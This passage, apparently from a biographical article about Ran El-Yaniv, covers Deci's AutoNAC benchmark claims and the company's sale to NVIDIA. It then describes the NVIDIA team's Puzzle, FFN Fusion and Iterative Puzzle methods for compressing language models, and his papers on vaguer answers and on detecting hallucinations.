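Deci (2020) announced that it had cut latency "by a factor of up to 11.8x". But much of the gain on one server core came from using 8-bit numbers, which cut ResNet-50's latency from 76 milliseconds to 21 before AutoNAC changed anything. The new design was 3.3 times faster than the 8-bit ResNet-50 on one core and 2.6 times faster on eight. On the laptop, 8-bit numbers didn't speed up ResNet-50 at all, so the redesign seems to account for most of the gain there. Deci doesn't explain why the gain was so much larger on that chip.

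The accuracy target was also looser than the one in AutoNAC's formula. ResNet-50 started at 76.45%, and Deci only had to stay above the MLPerf threshold of 75.7%.

Deci and Intel ran the models themselves, using MLPerf's task and rules, so the results were not third-party measurements. They entered the Open division, which, as Intel explains, allows changes to the network. The Closed division requires everyone to use an equivalent model, to give what Dell Technologies' *Deep Learning Performance with MLPerf Inference v0.7 Benchmark* calls an "apples to apples" comparison. Deci's claim to process three times as many images per core as other entrants compared its redesigned network with Closed entries. Some of the other results in that chart were unverified.

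Deci's own tests on NVIDIA chips show smaller gains. On the T4, with every network compiled and run at reduced precision, ResNet-50 classified 76.0% of ImageNet images correctly and took 0.944 milliseconds. DeciNet-2, which AutoNAC found, classified 75.4% correctly and took 0.679 milliseconds, making it about 1.4 times as fast. DeciNet-4 matched the 80.3% accuracy of EfficientNet-B2, another product of automatic search, but took 1.38 milliseconds instead of 1.95. On the Jetson Xavier NX, a small chip for robots and drones, another DeciNet was more than twice as fast as EfficientNet-B0 and slightly more accurate. A speedup of 1.4 to 3 times over a well-prepared network is still worth a lot to a company that runs it all day, and that range is probably a better guide to the gains than the 11.8.

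Deci also reported a 4.6-fold speedup for a video company that had already tried pruning (removing the less important weights), quantization and a better standard network. This test is closer to how a customer would use AutoNAC, but Deci did not name the customer or the network, so nobody else can repeat it.

Deci began with images and then moved into language. Gropp and Boudoukh, of Deci and Intel Labs, describe a later joint MLPerf entry that included language tasks. Deci then developed its own language models, called DeciLM, and in March 2024 launched a platform offering companies a set of proprietary models and the software to run them.

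### Funding and sale

Deci raised $55.1 million in three rounds. The first was a $9.1 million seed round, reported in Startups Magazine's *Deep learning startup crafting the next gen of AI raises $9.1M seed*. The American investor Insight Partners led the next two, of $21 million in 2021 and $25 million in July 2022. The last round valued the company at an estimated $200 million.

NVIDIA agreed to buy Deci in 2024, within a week of announcing a $700 million deal for another Israeli company, Run:ai. The commonly cited price of $300 million for Deci is an estimate from Calcalist's *Nvidia to acquire AI startup Deci for $300 million*. NVIDIA confirmed the deal in a statement to the newspaper and praised the team's knowledge of architecture search, but Calcalist quotes no price from the statement. If the estimate is right, Deci sold for about one and a half times its last valuation. NVIDIA dates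 the acquisition to May 2024 and has since dissolved Deci as a separate company.

El-Yaniv's June 2025 talk at the Technion was about Deci. In the abstract, which ACRC published, he promised "practical lessons from the startup journey", including its difficulties, and some discussion of how academic research relates to entrepreneurship. He was more specific in his white papers about how research and industry differ. He wrote that academic papers tend to ignore compilers, although no processor performs at its best without one. He considered very large models critical for research but thought their slowness was an economic barrier for companies. He also expected that within a few years industry would need models even larger than GPT-3, OpenAI's language model with 175 billion parameters.

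## NVIDIA: compressing large language models, and his present roles

After the sale, El-Yaniv and the Deci team worked on large language models at NVIDIA. ACRC's notice of June 2025 gave his title as Senior Director, which may have changed since. He was still working with the team in 2026, and *Nemotron-Labs-3-Puzzle-75B-A9B* (Bercovich, Abramovich and colleagues, 2026), an NVIDIA paper from July, lists him last. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026), from February, gives NVIDIA as his only affiliation, so he was probably still on leave from the Technion then. A July 2026 copy of his Technion page still listed his old post at Deci and didn't mention NVIDIA.

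Several of El-Yaniv's students work with him. Yonatan Geifman, Izik Golan and Mohammed Dabbah, who all took Technion degrees under him, co-wrote the four papers that describe the team's compression methods. Ido Galil, who compared the 523 classifiers, also co-wrote them.

### Choosing a version of each layer

A language model generates one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each of its many layers usually has an attention part, which relates a token to the ones before it, and a feed-forward part, which then processes each token separately. The model also stores attention data for every earlier token in a cache that grows with the length of the text and the number of people using the model.

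Developers usually make all the layers of a language model alike, which makes training easier, but some layers contribute little once training is over. In *Puzzle*, Bercovich, Ronen and colleagues (2024) take a trained model and look for a more efficient version of each layer. They presented the method in 2025 at ICML, a leading machine learning conference. Their main example was Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, which has 70 billion weights in 80 layers. They considered the original and five more efficient versions of each attention part, and the original and eight more efficient versions of each feed-forward part. In both cases, one option was to skip the part entirely. This gives 54 combinations per layer and about $10^{138}$ possible models, so nobody could test more than a tiny fraction of them.

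Bercovich and his co-authors therefore judge the parts one at a time. They first train each replacement to reproduce the original part's output given the same input. This small-scale knowledge distillation takes only about a billion tokens of text. They train the attention and feed-forward replacements separately, so they train at most 15 versions per layer instead of 54.

Then they put each replacement into the original model by itself and measure how much the model's predictions change. If the original model gives token $i$ a probability of $p_i$ and the altered model gives it $q_i$, the score is the average over many positions in a text of

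$$\sum_i p_i\ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

This is zero if the predictions are identical, and it grows as they become more different. The team also measures each replacement's memory use and its running time on the chip that will run the model.

The remaining task is to choose one version per layer. Let $x_{ij}$ be 1 if the new model uses version $j$ of layer $i$ and 0 if it doesn't. With $s_{ij}$ for the damage score, $t_{ij}$ for the running time and $m_{ij}$ for the memory, the problem is

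$$\min\sum_{i,j}s_{ij}x_{ij}\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{i,j}t_{ij}x_{ij}\le T,\quad\sum_{i,j}m_{ij}x_{ij}\le M,\quad\sum_j x_{ij}=1\ \text{for every layer } i.$$

This is a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some of the unknowns must be whole numbers. For example, in an invented model with three layers, each layer takes 4 milliseconds and a half-size version takes 2. The table gives the damage score for each choice.

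| Layer | Keep (4 ms) | Halve (2 ms) | Skip (0 ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 5 | 20 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 0 | 2 | 9 |

The full model takes 12 milliseconds. If the limit is 6 milliseconds, halving every layer meets it with a total damage of 8. The best choice is to keep A, skip B and halve C, which also takes 6 milliseconds but has a total damage of only 5. Three layers have 27 combinations, few enough to check by hand. For Llama's 80 layers, standard software finds a good solution within seconds.

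The chosen parts were trained separately, each on inputs from the original model, so the last step is to train the whole new model to match the original's predictions and internal values. This took 45 billion tokens, while Meta used 15 trillion to train the original. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test in many subjects, the new model scored 78.4% before this step and 80.2% after it, compared with 81.7% for the original. Also training it to predict the next word of real text mostly made the results worse, perhaps because the team didn't have Meta's training data.

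The finished model, Nemotron-51B, produced 2.17 times as many tokens per second as Llama-3.1-70B and kept 98.4% of that model's accuracy on average. It fits on a single H100, one of NVIDIA's data-centre chips. To run it, the team had to change NVIDIA's software, which could handle only models whose attention layers were all the same size. The speed and accuracy figures come from NVIDIA, but the company has released both the model and code for Puzzle, so outsiders can examine the search, which they couldn't do with AutoNAC.

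### Running layers side by side

Puzzle often removes attention parts and leaves long sequences of feed-forward parts, which normally run one after another. In *FFN Fusion*, a NeurIPS conference paper, Bercovich, Dabbah and colleagues (2025) found that many of them can run in parallel. Leaving aside some rescaling, two consecutive parts $F_1$ and $F_2$ turn an input $X$ into $X+F_1(X)+F_2(X+F_1(X))$. Fusion replaces this with $X+F_1(X)+F_2(X)$, so $F_2$ no longer has to wait for $F_1$. The two parts then amount to one wider part, which is faster on a group of GPUs because they must exchange results after every layer. The change does little harm if $F_2$ depends only weakly on $F_1$. The team measured this dependence by removing layers one at a time and checking the effect on later ones. Puzzle had cut Llama-3.1-405B to 253 billion weights, leaving 50 layers in a row without attention, and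 the team merged 49 of them into four. The MMLU score fell from 84.2% to 82.8%, then rose to 85.2% after more distillation. For a single user, the original model wrote 41 tokens per second, the Puzzle version 63 and the fused version 71. Most of the 1.71-fold speedup came from Puzzle, and fusion added about 12%.

### A model that writes out its reasoning

In February 2026 the team applied Puzzle to gpt-oss-120B, an OpenAI model with public weights that writes out its reasoning before it answers. In this mixture-of-experts model, each layer has 128 small feed-forward parts, called experts, instead of a single larger one, and uses only a few of them for each token. The team removed a quarter of the experts, mostly from the later layers, which left 88 billion weights. They also limited eight of the 18 attention layers that had covered the whole text to the latest 8,192 tokens (Bercovich, Ailon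 and colleagues, 2026, *Extending Puzzle for Mixture-of-Experts Reasoning Models with Application to GPT-OSS Acceleration*).

Puzzle's usual scores were poorly suited to judging that second change because they measure the effect on the next token. That token mostly depends on nearby text, so the scores can miss the importance of a layer that the model needs only for facts much earlier in the text. The team instead scored each attention change by how well the altered model did on AA-LCR, a test of reasoning over long documents.

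On eight H100s, the compressed model produced 1.63 times as many tokens per second as the original with long texts and 1.22 times as many with short ones. On a single H100, where the original left little memory free, it produced 2.82 times as many. The table compares the two models at the three levels of reasoning effort users can choose, with both caches in the same 8-bit format.

| Effort | Average score, original | Average score, compressed | AA-LCR, original | AA-LCR, compressed | Tokens written, relative to original |
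|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 58.2 | 58.7 | 46.8 | 40.8 | 1.09 |
| Medium | 52.9 | 54.9 | 41.5 | 35.8 | 1.57 |
| Low | 44.7 | 48.4 | 34.8 | 28.8 | 1.28 |

The averages are misleading because they suggest that compression did not lower performance. AA-LCR fell by about six points at every level, even though the team had used that test to decide which attention layers to change. Another long-text test, RULER, rose by about ten points at high effort. The team had also adjusted how the compressed model represents distant positions in a text, and acknowledges that a similar adjustment might have helped the original. Without RULER, the average at high effort is 59.1 for the compressed model and 60.0 for the original.

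At medium and low effort, the compressed model is ahead even without RULER, but it also writes more. At medium effort its output is 57% longer, which cancels nearly all of a 1.63-fold gain in speed and more than cancels a 1.22-fold one. Bercovich and colleagues warn about this problem and recommend counting completed requests instead of tokens. By that measure, they report an improvement of up to 1.29 times.

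### When layers affect each other

Puzzle adds up its damage scores as if the layers didn't interact. In the three-layer example, B and C might do overlapping work, so the model works well without B only while C is intact. With B removed, halving C might add 6 to the damage instead of 2. The chosen model's total damage would then be 9, and halving all three layers could have been better.

The July 2026 paper introduces Iterative Puzzle to deal with this. The team compresses the model a little, trains it briefly to recover, measures all the scores again and repeats the process. In the example, Iterative Puzzle would skip B first. With the new scores, halving C would do a damage of 6 and halving A only 5, so it would halve A and finish with a damage of 8.

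The team used this on Nemotron-3-Super, an NVIDIA model with 120.7 billion weights. Besides attention and mixture-of-experts layers, it has Mamba layers, which carry forward a fixed-size summary of earlier text instead of a growing cache. In the first round, Bercovich and colleagues shrank both the experts and the Mamba summaries by a quarter. In the second, they cut the experts to 60% of their original size, and in the third they halved the average number of experts used for each token. The cuts varied widely between layers, with some keeping 62% of the expert capacity available to each token and others less than 9%. The final model has 75.3 billion weights and uses 9.3 billion of them for each token.

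On a server with eight B200s, a newer NVIDIA chip, both models delivered 100 tokens per second to each user. At that speed, the compressed model served 2.03 times as many tokens in total as the original with fairly short prompts and long answers, and 1.60 times as many with long prompts and short answers. The gain in memory was larger. A single H100 could handle eight million-token requests at once with the compressed model, but only one with the original.

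The average benchmark score fell from 71.9 to 70.7. In the 4-bit versions, mathematics results barely changed, but the score on Arena-Hard, a test of following instructions, fell from 72.6 to 69.0. The score on a test of fixing real software problems fell from 58.7 to 56.9. These losses are small for a model with 38% fewer weights, though they could matter to someone who mainly uses the model for coding.

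Both models can also generate text faster by predicting several tokens ahead and then checking the predictions. With this turned on, the compressed model's advantage for long answers drops from 2.03 times to about 1.5 times. An operator would probably use it, so 1.5 is the more realistic figure for long answers.

The evidence that repeated scoring helps is only modest. Making the same cuts in three steps gave an average of 69.1 over ten results, compared with 68.5 for a single step. AA-LCR improved most, by 2.2 points, while instruction following got slightly worse. The gain fits the idea that layers interact, but ordinary Puzzle, which treats them as independent, came within 0.6 points, so that assumption seems to work quite well at this level of compression. The difference may be larger for the more extreme compression the team plans to try next.

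They also tested whether a model needs all its capacity to read a prompt. A smaller version read the prompt and passed its stored data to the 75-billion-weight model, which wrote the answer. This made reading long prompts 5% to 7% faster. The average score stayed at 79.9 with the milder of two smaller versions and fell to 78.7 with the more aggressive one. It fell to 72.8 when the more aggressive version also wrote the answer.

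### Academic papers and public statements

El-Yaniv has also continued his academic work on when to trust a model's answers. His February 2026 paper with Goren and Galil extends their earlier method of giving vaguer answers, which worked on image categories, to long texts. A biography may contain dozens of claims, and withholding all of it because one date is doubtful would be wasteful.

Goren and colleagues have a language model split its draft into single claims and assign a confidence level to each. When a claim's confidence is below a chosen threshold, the model writes a series of less specific versions, and the method keeps the most specific one that meets the threshold. "Born on July 24, 1897" might become "born in July 1897" or "born in 1897". If no version meets the threshold, the method drops the claim. The model then rewrites the remaining claims as ordinary prose.

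Coverage here is the share of the original information that survives. A claim contains more information if it fits fewer people. In tests with five language models, the method gave a better balance between errors and lost information than seven alternatives. Compared with deleting doubtful claims, it reduced the error averaged over all levels of coverage by up to 36%. An automated checker looked for each claim on Wikipedia and counted the claim as wrong if it found no support. This may favour the method somewhat, because Wikipedia is more likely to support a vague claim than a precise one, even when both are true.

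*Learning on LLM Output Signatures for Gray-Box Behavior Analysis* (Bar-Shalom, Frasca et al., 2025), co-written by El-Yaniv's doctoral student Guy Bar-Shalom, presents a method meant to detect when a language model has made something up and when a given text was part of its training data. The method uses the model's output probabilities, without access to its internal workings. Many earlier methods used only the probability of each token that actually appeared. But when that probability is 0.5, there may be one other token that was about as likely, or dozens with probabilities of about 0.01 each.

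Their detector is a small network with about a million weights. At each step it receives the highest probabilities in order, along with the probability and rank of the token that appeared. It did better than earlier methods that also rely on outputs, and it worked on language models not used in its training. It takes about a hundred-thousandth of a second per case, so it could check a model's answers as the model writes them. Training it requires collecting labelled examples, which simpler rules based on a single threshold largely avoid.

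ML Anthology also lists a 2026 paper by Galil, Moshe Kimhi and El-Yaniv on how badly small changes to stored weights can damage a neural network.

El-Yaniv takes no position on AI risk or regulation on his Technion page or in the abstract of his 2025 talk. *Puzzle* mentions artificial general intelligence in its introduction only as one reason companies build ever larger models, then turns to what those models cost to run. In their paper on output signatures, Bar-Shalom, El-Yaniv and six colleagues call detecting invented answers and known training data "crucial for safe and reliable deployment". This is a view about the reliability of today's models and doesn't show what he thinks about larger dangers from AI.
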